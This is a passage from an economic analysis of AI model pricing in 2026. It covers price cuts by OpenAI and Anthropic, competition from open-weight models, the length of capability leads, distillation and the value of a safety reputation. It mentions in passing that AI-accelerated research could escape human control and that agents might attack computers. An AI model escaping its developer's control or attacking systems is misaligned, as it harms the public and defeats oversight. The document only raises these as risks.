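| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 5.00 | Input down 50%, output down 58% |

Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra only three weeks after launching GPT-5.6, whereas such cuts often come months after a launch. The August price cut to GPT-5.6 Sol was a promotion that would last at least until November 21, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum. By then OpenAI had released a successor at half the promotional price.

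On September 1, Anthropic cut the price of cached input for its top model but left the prices of new input and output unchanged. Cached input makes up most of what coding agents use. Woolf puts the share at 96 to 99 percent and estimates that the cut saved agents' users 70 to 75 percent. That estimate is right if the share refers to the bill, but the saving is smaller if it refers to tokens. With 97 percent cached input, 2 percent new input and 1 percent output, a million tokens cost $1.67 on Fable 5 and about 94 cents on Fable 5.1, a saving of 44 percent.

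On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. According to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had half the list price of Opus 5.5, but Woolf calls it a "dud" on performance, and OpenAI replaced it within a week. Given Sol's weak performance, the two models may have differed less in cost per task than in list price.

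OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, the day Anthropic filed to go public. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* that at medium effort the model scored 15 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional tasks, at about a third of the cost per task. OpenAI had already been cutting prices for three months, so it hardly needed the filing as a reason to release a cheaper model.

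### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Prices have fallen most steeply for customers who need only last year's level of ability. OpenAI reported in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna cost roughly 6 percent as much per task as frontier models of comparable performance had a year earlier. That is equivalent to the price halving about every three months.

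This figure comes from the company that sells the product, and it depends heavily on one price cut. At Luna's price the day before the cut, the same comparison would have given about 30 percent, so the cut turned a threefold fall over the year into a seventeenfold one. The rate from July 2025 to July 2026 is therefore a poor guide to the next twelve months.

Prices near the top fell just as abruptly over shorter periods. If Anthropic's comparison is fair, buyers could get Fable 5.1's performance for 60 percent less three weeks after that model's release. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 26 days earlier at five times the price for both input and output. Annual rates calculated from these two comparisons would be unreliable, because both come from the busiest month of a price war. But the comparisons show that a developer may have little time to earn back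 the cost of reaching a particular level of ability.

The price of the best available model has not fallen in the same way. Anthropic's top list price was $15 and $75 in May 2025, $5 and $25 that November, and $10 and $50 in September 2026. A frontier developer keeps replacing its models, so it can avoid the falling price of old capabilities as long as customers will pay more for new ones.

### Passing on savings or matching a rival

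Both companies said their September cuts passed savings on to customers. A price cut that follows a fall in costs does less damage than one forced by a rival. The developer in the earlier example charges $10 for a job that costs $4 to serve, and needs $8 million a year for training, research and staff.

| Invented example, per job | Before the cut | Cost and price both halve | Price halves, cost unchanged |
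|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $5 | $5 |
| Serving cost | $4 | $2 | $4 |
| Surplus | $6 | $3 | $1 |
| Inference margin | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Jobs needed to cover $8 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 million | 8 million |

When cost and price both halve, the inference margin stays at 60 percent, but the surplus on each job falls from $6 to $3. The developer then needs twice as many jobs to pay for its research. To keep the $6 surplus, it could lower the price by only the $2 it saved. A company's accounts can therefore show a steady margin while the surplus on each job shrinks.

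The two kinds of cut also overlap. A company with no rivals would keep part of any saving. In the simplest textbook case, where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it would pass on half. So when a developer passes on everything it saves, competition is probably part of the reason for the cut.

Anthropic's explanation of the Opus 5.5 price seems plausible. The company said the model takes less computing to serve than Opus 5, and it cut input and output prices by a modest 20 percent. Lower serving costs don't as easily explain the 80 percent cut in Luna's price. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that engineering work by GPT-5.6 Sol had reduced the cost of serving models by 20 percent. If that was the whole saving, Luna's new price would cover its serving costs only if its inference margin had been at least 75 percent before the cut. OpenAI also reported a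 gain of more than 15 percent in token-generation efficiency, but counting that separately lowers the required margin only to about 71 percent.

OpenAI may have launched Luna at a price far above cost, saved much more than those two figures suggest, or begun to sell it at a loss. OpenAI credits years of improvements. Whatever the mix of reasons, Luna now earns at most 20 cents on tokens that used to earn a dollar, so even if serving it cost nothing, the surplus per token would be small.

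Competition had given OpenAI a reason to cut Luna's price that far. A chart that OpenAI published with the cut, which Woolf reproduces, implies that Luna at its old price would have offered less performance for the money than a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (Stenlund, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the summer's cuts came while DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, were gaining business customers in America and Europe.

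### How open-weight models press prices down

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models are open-weight, so any company with suitable hardware can run them and sell access without having to recover the cost of training. Two hosts running the same parameters sell nearly the same product. Bertrand's conditions therefore fit these hosts much better than they fit OpenAI and Anthropic, and competition among the hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the models.

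That price limits what the developer of a closed model can charge, even for customers who never switch. If hosts offer a job for 50 cents, and a customer thinks a closed model's better work is worth 30 cents more, the developer can charge that customer at most 80 cents. When the hosts' price falls to 20 cents, the limit drops to 50 cents, even though the closed model is as good as before. The analyst Nick Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". He wrote this after Meta published the parameters of Muse Spark Open, from which it earns nothing directly. A company with another source of income can push prices down this way without winning the price war.

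The pressure is clearest among the small models. DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output. When Luna came out in June, its output cost 21 times as much. The July cut reduced that to about four times. GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents for input, which was less than DeepSeek's April price, and 50 cents for output, which was still more. Among the most capable models, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of ability, at 60 percent of the price.

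Large companies have begun moving to cheaper open models. AT&T, which processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs roughly 40 percent of its AI work on open models and aims for 70 percent within a year, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The company's data chief said that cost is a major factor in choosing a model at this volume.

On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models handled 11 percent of tokens in April, 29 percent in June and 36 percent in July. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56 percent for August, and heise online (2026) reported in October that the share had passed 70 percent. In a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, a similar service, open-weight models produced 69.1 percent of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed, according to Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

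Open-weight models have a far lower share of spending than of tokens. In August they took 14 percent of the gateway's estimated spending, because a token from a closed model cost about 7.8 times as much on average. If that ratio had stayed the same, a 70 percent share of tokens would be about 23 percent of spending. These figures are rough, because Vercel values every request at the list price, which ignores discounts, and its July report counted only four Chinese developers as open-weight. Tokens are also a poor measure of work done, since a model can gain share by writing at length to solve a simple problem.

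Neither gateway covers the whole market. Many customers buy directly from a developer or pay for a subscription, and Woolf says people go to OpenRouter particularly for open-weight models. Tunguz cautions that open models are still a fraction of all inference. The gateways' data is better evidence of what buyers do when switching is easy than of how much business Anthropic or OpenAI has lost.

Open-weight models' share of spending on the gateway rose from less than 4 percent in April to June to 8.6 percent in July. Vercel traced more than 90 percent of that growth to Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Their new models cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's and do some of the agent work that closed models used to dominate. Vercel concluded that price competition was happening in the part of the market with the least money. That was a fair reading of the July figures,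 but in September Anthropic and OpenAI cut the prices of their larger models.

### Lower prices, higher spending

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending software company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war is reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI and to raise prices later. He sees developers releasing cheaper models that businesses move to, while also cutting the price of their most expensive ones. He said optimistic investors assume that better models will command ever higher prices, but "that is not how normal technology makes it to market".

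OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was more hopeful about the July cuts. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* quotes her as writing that they "expand the range of work that becomes practical". A job not worth doing at $1 may be worth doing a thousand times at 20 cents, so customers could spend more in total even though each token costs less.

Total spending has kept rising. On Vercel's gateway, customers bought 59 percent more tokens in July than in June and spent 37 percent more, while the average price per token fell by 13.6 percent. The average price fell by another 23.2 percent in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). By Vercel's October report, it had fallen to 43.3 percent of its April level, and spending was still growing. The four largest frontier developers' share of spending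 on the gateway fell in July, but total spending grew so quickly that their sales there still rose by more than a quarter that month.

These figures support Friar's argument less than they seem to. The average price fell in July because customers switched to cheaper models, not because list prices fell. If customers had kept June's mix of models, the average would have hardly changed. Spending rose because businesses found more uses for AI, and some of them would have done so at the old prices. In later months, list-price cuts and switching both lowered the average. The rise in the open-weight share from 56 to 70 percent would by itself lower the average by about a quarter.

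The best test would be how much more customers buy when one model's price falls and little else changes. Tunguz (2025), discussing OpenRouter's 2025 data, reports that demand responded only weakly to price and that closed developers kept their pricing power in critical work. This is encouraging for a company that charges more than its rivals, but discouraging for one that cuts its price hoping to sell much more.

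The extra sales also have to be very large. After an 80 percent cut, a developer must sell and serve five times as many tokens to collect the same revenue. In the invented example above, a developer that halves its price without lowering its costs needs six times as many jobs to keep the same surplus. Kharazian and Friar could therefore both be right, with customers spending more on AI every year while developers keep less of that money.

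Customers can also switch to cheaper suppliers when their bills rise. Tinder, the dating service, estimated in January that it would spend about $1 million on AI that year. By July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year, and its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said he did not want another tenfold increase. Kuruvila considers today's frontier models capable enough for about 90 percent of the company's tasks, and Tinder has started sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models.

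## What a capability lead is worth in price, and how long it lasts

A developer has a capability lead when its best model outperforms the best alternative a customer could buy. How much more it can charge depends on the size of that lead and how many customers care about it. Kuruvila estimates that today's frontier models can do about 90 percent of Tinder's tasks. If that is true of a company, the other 10 percent might still justify a higher price for a better model.

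### Why buyers pay for the gap

Economists call products vertically differentiated when buyers agree on which is better but differ in how much they value quality. A bank and a student may both prefer the same model, but the bank will pay more for it because a mistake costs the bank more.

In the simplest version, a buyer of type *t* values a model of quality *q* at *t* × *q* dollars, and types are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The leader and its rival each sell a model that costs nothing to run. The rival sells at cost, so its model is free, while the leader charges a price *p*. If the leader's quality is higher by *g*, its model is worth *t* × *g* dollars more to a buyer, who chooses it if that exceeds *p*. The leader therefore sells to buyers with *t* above *p*/*g*, who make up a share 1 − *p*/*g* of the market. Its revenue per buyer in the market is *p*(1 − *p*/*g*), which is highest when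 *p* = *g*/2. At that price, the leader serves half the buyers.

| Leader's quality | Rival's quality | Leader's best price | Leader's revenue per buyer in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No rival | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Customers pay extra only for the gap in quality between the leader's model and its rival's. If the leader doubles its model's quality but the rival stays one point behind, the leader earns nothing more and customers get the improvement free.

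Better models often cost more to run, which takes a larger share of the leader's profit when the gap is small. If each job costs the leader *e* more than it costs the rival, the leader's best markup over its own cost falls from *g*/2 to (*g* − *e*)/2. With a gap of 1 and an extra cost of 0.50, the markup is 0.25 and a quarter of buyers choose the leader. Its profit is a quarter of what it would be if the two models cost the same to run.

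Companies that host open-weight models compete with one another, so it is fair to treat them as a rival that sells at cost. A closed rival would charge more than cost, so the leader could charge more too, but its premium would still be small. If the leader's model has a quality of 10 and the rival's has 9, and each company sets its best price given the other's, the leader would charge about 0.65 and the rival about 0.29.

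Many companies use several suppliers, but the economic model has each buyer choose only one. It also leaves out the cheaper AI models that real developers sell, which compete with their best ones. The even spread of buyers it assumes is unrealistic too. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from companies in Ramp's data.

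The most important omission is probably that a small improvement in quality can cause a large jump in value. A computer program that almost works may be worth nothing. If only one model can do a task, the customer's alternatives are to hire a human expert or go without. Until a second model can do the task, the leader can therefore charge far more than it could if value rose smoothly with quality.

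### What the best models cost, and how well they sold

In September 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had list prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, twice what Anthropic charged for Opus 5. OpenAI justified the price with a new ability, calling Astra "the world's best computer use model" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Astra works through browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does, so developers don't have to build a connection to each one.

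Despite equal list prices, the cost per task differed. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran both models as coding agents, Astra did as well as Fable 5 and each task cost less than half as much (Beliūnas, 2026, *How to Use GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI Model Jensen Huang Called AGI*). But Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, had come out two days before Astra with much cheaper cached input, which cut an agent's bill by 44 percent in the earlier example. Astra and Fable 5.1 were therefore probably much closer in cost.

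Opus 5.5 put more pressure on these prices, since Anthropic presented it as Fable 5.1's equal at a list price 60 percent lower. The saving for coding agents is about 50 percent, because Fable 5.1's cached input was already cheap. With the token mix used earlier, a million tokens cost about 47 cents on Opus 5.5 and 94 cents on Fable 5.1.

A developer without close rivals would have little reason to sell something nearly as good as its best product at half the price, but Anthropic had close rivals. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局* (2026), Sam Altman pointed out in July that GPT-5.6 Sol was already half the price of Fable 5 and said he would happily sell it for a quarter. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at a fifth of Fable's list price.

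The claim that Fable 5 sold slowly comes from an August Financial Times report, which combined Ramp's billing data with information from people close to the companies. Týden.cz's *FT* (2026), a Czech summary, says Fable had settled at about 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after its launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, gives Ramp's July spending breakdown, with Fable 5 at 8.0 percent and Opus 4.8, which had half the list price, at 28.0 percent. The ten models listed add up to 63 percent, so Fable 5's share of spending on those models was about 13 percent.

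Analysts and investors told the Financial Times that the main reasons were that the price was high and older models were good enough. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, said customers no longer automatically choose the most powerful model. Accel has invested nearly $1 billion in Anthropic, so he had no obvious motive to say this.

Price was not the only obstacle. Anthropic took Fable 5 off sale in June under pressure from the Trump administration, which cited national security, and restored access on July 1. The interruption affected early sales, but it doesn't easily explain why the share had levelled off by late August. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, said Retool does not use Fable at all because nearly all its contracts promise to delete customers' data. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*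 (Сизов, 2026) quotes a post in which Kharazian blamed both the price and the data rule. Fable 5's sales therefore understate what customers would have paid for its abilities alone.

Anthropic may also have wanted the price to limit demand. In the spring, Claude Code was so popular that the company had repeated outages and ran short of computing capacity. A company short of capacity can reasonably price the model that uses the most computing power for the few customers who need it most.

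Anthropic's growth in the early summer did not depend mainly on Fable 5. Its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison quotes. If Ramp's customers were typical, Fable 5's 8 percent share would be worth about $5 billion a year. That is less than a third of the increase, even if none of the spending had moved from older Claude models.

### How OpenAI caught up

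Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time in the share of Ramp's customers paying for its products, 34.4 percent to 32.3 percent. Kharazian already doubted that the lead would last. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, he warned that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that customers could switch at little cost.

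By August, OpenAI's sales to Ramp's customers were growing faster than Anthropic's. In mid-September, users of the gateway OpenRouter spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in about two and a half years. PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic* attributes this to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had then been on sale for about two weeks.

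The Wall Street Journal's account in October, summarized in 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), used OpenRouter data on about 120,000 businesses. Anthropic received three-quarters of what these businesses spent on Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of the year, but only about half in September. In Ramp's data, which showed a closer contest, OpenAI's sales passed Anthropic's in mid-September for the first time since December, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week. OpenRouter's and Ramp's customers both lean towards technology companies, which are probably quicker than most to try a new model.

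Astra is unlikely to have been the main cause, because OpenAI was already gaining in August, before Astra existed as a product. Many of the founders and analysts in the Journal's account saw the cheaper GPT-5.6 models as the turning point. Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, said these models gave OpenAI a kind of product that Anthropic did not really have. Hsu said GPT-5.6 was a major reason Retool now mostly uses OpenAI's models, which he estimates cost the company about 20 percent less. Astra was a strong model and may have added to the shift, but much of the movement was towards good models at lower prices.

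Some customers who switched developers moved to prices below the published ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a report by The Information that OpenAI offered discounts to customers including the coding company Replit and the training company DataCamp, and that the software company Rippling moved coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. OpenAI can fund such discounts with investors' money, so sales won this way are weak evidence that its models were better. But they undermine the argument in 华尔街见闻 that Anthropic's business customers would buy no less if its prices rose by 75 percent.

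Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals' in practical quality, and writes that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. This would have narrowed the gap with OpenAI, which OpenAI was also narrowing itself. He reports that Anthropic's revenue still rose 45 percent over the quarter.

Ramp's figures also suggest that customers moved work without closing accounts. From July to October, the share of its businesses paying Anthropic stayed near 44 percent and the share paying OpenAI near 40 percent, even as spending shifted. In October, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, and 56.8 percent paid for any AI, so at least 28.6 percent, about half of the AI buyers, must have paid both companies. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, had earlier counted 16 percent paying both, up from 8 percent a year before.

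A customer with accounts at two developers can compare their models on its own work and move each kind of task to the one that offers more for the money. This makes a lead easier to sell, because the customer can start using a better model the day it appears, but the leading developer can also lose its price premium sooner. David Zhu, whose company Reevo moved work from Anthropic to OpenAI to save money and avoid relying on one developer, said his preference could change again.

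### What the hardest tasks are worth

A better model can be worth far more than a cheaper one when failure is expensive. In the invented example below, the cheaper model costs $1 per attempt, and a person must check every attempt with either model, which costs another $20. The customer retries until one succeeds. The last column gives the highest price at which the better model is still worth using.

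| Invented example | Cheaper model succeeds | Better model succeeds | Highest worthwhile price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 60% | 90% | $11.50 |
| Same task after the cheaper model improves | 85% | 90% | $2.24 |
| Easy task | 95% | 99% | $1.88 |

In the first row, the cheaper model's expected cost per success is $35 ($21 divided by 0.6). The better model can cost over eleven times as much per attempt and still match that, because it saves so much checking. Once the cheaper model succeeds 85 percent of the time, most of the premium is gone, even though the better model hasn't gotten worse.

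Some customers clearly belong in the first row. Michael Szklarski, co-founder of the video game company ReadyM, told the Journal that his company often needs frontier models and prefers Fable 5.1. But he was queuing outside an Anthropic event partly to ask its engineers how to cut the cost.

Ramp's October data gives the broadest view of such spending. Kharazian found that Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra took 69.5 percent of spending on models, up from 67.7 percent in September. This is good news for frontier developers but weak evidence about the premium at $10 and $50, because the group includes Opus 5.5 and the Sol models, which cost much less. Those cheaper models may have drawn the extra spending. The average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month, while spending on tokens grew 2.1 percent for OpenAI and 0.5 percent for Anthropic. On those figures, customers used over a quarter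 more tokens for roughly the same money.

New uses of AI may also need less capable models than existing uses do. Engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but they were spending less than earlier in the summer. Customer service's share grew from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, and Kharazian expects it to rely on fast, cheap models. A specialized model has to match the best general model only at its one job, and Kharazian writes in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* that models designed for particular business uses also threaten the two companies' growth.

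The hardest tasks still command a premium, but the customers paying it are few and similar to one another. Kharazian describes the top 1 percent of spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Their median spending was $10,200 per employee per month in October, compared with $16.32 for the median business. A fall in technology investment could shrink the market for the best models even if no rival caught up.

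### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the lag of open-weight models as the time since a closed model first reached the same level. The result depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI, a research organization, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*, using a broad index of ability and narrower tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different broad index, and *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

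| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Broad index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Broad index, average since January | 4 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Broad index, best open model at its release | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
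| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The larger numbers for late 2026 come from narrower tests, so they don't prove that open models are falling further behind. The difference between public and private benchmarks is more informative, because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a customer's own work is more like a private one. The practical lead over open models is therefore probably longer than the broad indexes suggest.

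The 3.4-month figure is also low because it measures the lag at release, when an open model is closest to the frontier. If the next open model comes out three months later, the lag grows from 3.4 months to 6.4 before it falls again.

Individual releases can still come very close to the frontier. Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, about six weeks after the launch of Fable 5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the tests, so these counts probably overstate Kimi K3's relative performance, but Fable 5 still did better on most of the tests.

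The nearest alternative to a top model is usually another closed model. In Epoch AI's data from May, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2 on the broad index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. Epoch equates 8 points with four months, so the 3 points between the highest and lowest of these scores would represent about six weeks. The uncertainty in each score is larger than the differences between them. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6.

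Leads on particular kinds of work can last longer. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June analyst note for the data company PitchBook, put the half-life of benchmark leads at six to twelve months. At the time, Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 69.2 percent to 58.6 percent on a software engineering test. The summer's events suggest a shorter period. Astra matched Fable 5's coding score three months after Fable 5 launched, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only a little over two of those months. Rolfes expected customers' dependence on Claude Code to protect Anthropic for longer than any benchmark lead would.

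SpaceXAI, the AI company run by Elon Musk, is also gaining on both leaders in customers. The share of Ramp's businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3 percent. Kharazian expects a three-way race that puts more pressure on prices. In the pricing model, a third developer matters most if it produces the second-best AI model, because the second-best model limits what the leader can charge.

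The quality gap produced by a lag in months also depends on how fast frontier quality is rising. If quality rises by *v* points a month and the rival trails by *m* months, the gap is *v* × *m* points and the leader's best price is half of that. At 2 points a month and a four-month lag, the gap is 8 points. If progress slows to 1 point a month and the rival stays four months behind, the gap and the price both halve.

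Slowing down is therefore expensive for a leader. A developer that stopped improving its models for four months while its rival kept going would lose its entire premium. An agreement to slow down would protect the premium only if it also slowed the followers, so that they took longer to close the gap. The calculation treats all points on the index as equally valuable to customers, which they surely aren't, but a leader that slowed down alone would still lose some of its premium.

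### What narrows the gap

Followers have an easier job than leaders because they know what is possible and can often find out how it was done, most simply from published research. Every later developer could use the scaling laws that some of Anthropic's founders worked out at OpenAI to estimate roughly how much a model would improve with more computing power. Frontier developers now publish less about how they improve their models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot release their models' parameters, so rivals can study and build on the finished models.

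Staff also carry methods between companies. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, as did Sutskever, who founded SSI. In July The Information reported that OpenAI was guarding a technique that halved the cost of inference. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the report, a person familiar with the technique said OpenAI wanted to keep it secret even from other employees, because rival laboratories would soon adopt it if it leaked. If OpenAI's fear was justified, a cost advantage may last no longer than a capability lead.

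A follower can also use distillation, which means sending the leader's model a large number of questions, recording the answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. Price cuts make this cheaper too. A billion tokens of output cost $50,000 at Fable 5.1's list price and $20,000 at Opus 5.5's. Closed developers forbid distillation in their terms of service, but they have to find the offenders among ordinary customers.

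A follower that distills a leader's model learns mainly what that model can already do, and it can't begin until the model is available. It still needs enough computing power to train a large model of its own. Distillation can therefore keep a follower within a few months of the leader, but is unlikely by itself to put it ahead.

### Using AI research to stay ahead

Anthropic's stated response is to use its models to speed up its own research. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" in this way. That interpretation is easier to understand given how short these leads are. Rolfes reports that Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, but even a much smaller increase in research speed would matter.

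Faster research from better models preserves a lead only if it widens the gap at least as fast as copying closes it. Suppose each point of model quality adds *b* points of progress a month for the developer that has it, and the follower closes a fraction *c* of the gap each month by copying. The gap then grows by (*b* − *c*) times its size every month. If *b* is 5 percent and *c* is 10 percent, the gap halves in about 14 months. If the two values are reversed, it doubles in about the same time.

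Nobody has published reliable values for either rate. Before AI did much research, *b* was close to zero, and copying could erode any lead that a developer did not renew by other means. Anthropic's plan is in effect a bet that *b* will overtake *c*. If it does, a small lead could grow large and very profitable, but critics fear the same process could escape human control.

The bet is less favourable against OpenAI than against the open-weight developers. OpenAI also uses its own models for research, so both companies benefit from the feedback. The feedback can add little to a lead of a few weeks, and one failed training run could reverse that lead. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, which favours the company with the most computing power. Kharazian thinks SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing power.

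Selling the models weakens the effect further. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, AI agents did research for about $4 an hour in API fees. A rival laboratory can use a released model in much the same way, so it gets part of the speed-up. Anthropic limits this somewhat. Nolan reports that Opus 5.5 has the same safeguards on frontier AI development as Fable 5.1, which presumably make both models less useful to anyone building a competitor.

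A developer could keep more of the advantage by using its best model only internally. But it would then give up revenue from the model customers would pay the highest premium for, and would have to persuade investors to cover the cost of training it.

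## What a reputation for safety is worth, and what keeps customers from leaving

When rival models are only weeks behind, a developer that charges more needs something other than performance to keep its customers. For Anthropic, the two candidates are its reputation for safety and the cost of switching to another supplier.

### Three meanings of safety

In a sales pitch, "safety" can mean that the product works reliably and keeps the buyer's data secure. It can mean that the product is less likely to embarrass the buyer, as when a shop's chatbot insults a customer or promises a refund the shop doesn't give. Or it can mean that the model is less likely to harm the world, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

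A buyer gets most of the benefit of secure data and a polite chatbot, so it has a commercial reason to pay for them. Lower risk to the world benefits everyone, including people who buy from a rival or don't use AI at all. Suppose that each year a safeguard costs a developer $100 million and prevents $8 billion in expected harm, spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people. The safeguard is worth 80 times its cost, but a customer with 10,000 employees would value it at only $10,000 a year, even if it counted the harm to all of them as its own. If 2,000 such customers each paid that much, they would cover a fifth of the cost. Each could also save money by leaving the others to pay, since the safeguard would protect it whether or not it paid.

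The three meanings overlap somewhat. An agent that attacks strangers' computers might also damage its owner's, so research on preventing one helps prevent the other. A buyer that can't inspect how a developer handles data may take the developer's concern about catastrophe as a sign that it is careful in general. Some companies also want a supplier that their staff and customers approve of. But in each case the buyer is paying for a private benefit, and a developer could probably provide that benefit with much less work on catastrophic risk than a safety mission requires.

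### Little evidence of a safety premium

There is little evidence that buyers pay more for a developer's safety reputation, and hardly any of it concerns risk to the world. The most direct support comes from a 2024 survey of corporate buyers by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which Willison (2024) quotes. When asked why they moved to a new model, 46 percent of organizations named security and safety, 44 percent named price and 42 percent named performance. A buyer worried only about its own data would also have named security and safety, so the survey doesn't show how many buyers cared about risk to the world. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic. It linked Anthropic's gains that year to performance, since customers switched when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

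The Decoder reports on a later survey of technology chiefs at large companies, in which more than a third of the companies preferred closed models, partly because of concerns about data security, and trust in frontier developers had grown over two years. That preference and trust help closed developers compete with open-weight ones, but they give Anthropic no advantage over OpenAI, since respondents trusted both.

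*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which individual users chose between AI assistants whose features and prices varied at random. The amount users would pay to avoid a feature was estimated as the monthly price increase that would put them off equally. By this measure, they would pay $11.20 a month to keep people from reading their conversations, rising to $15.24 for highly sensitive tasks. They would pay $6.46 a month to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training.

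These are large sums next to a $20 subscription, though people often say in experiments that they would pay more than they do in practice. All three features protect the user, and business buyers seem to care about the same things. Retool did not accept Anthropic's rule on keeping Fable users' data, despite Anthropic's good reputation.

The other study, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), asked people what they would pay for AI agents that handle everyday tasks. People who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict how much. The study measured trust in AI generally, not in a particular developer. If the pattern also holds for developers, a trusted name would bring in more customers but would not let the developer charge each of them more. The extra customers would help cover fixed costs but would offer little protection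 when a rival cuts its price.

The best case for a premium comes from business spending in early 2026. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* describes Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as roughly comparable, with Codex cheaper and arguably better on some tests. Yet Anthropic won about 70 percent of its contests with OpenAI among businesses buying AI for the first time, and was turning away revenue because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Kharazian suggested that Anthropic had become "cool", and connected this to the backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

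### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The dispute was over two limits in Anthropic's contracts with the American military, which prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department in January to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the deadline expired.

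Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the label covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers could carry on as before. Hegseth had implied a much wider ban, under which anyone who does business with the military could not do business with Anthropic, so customers had to plan for both readings.

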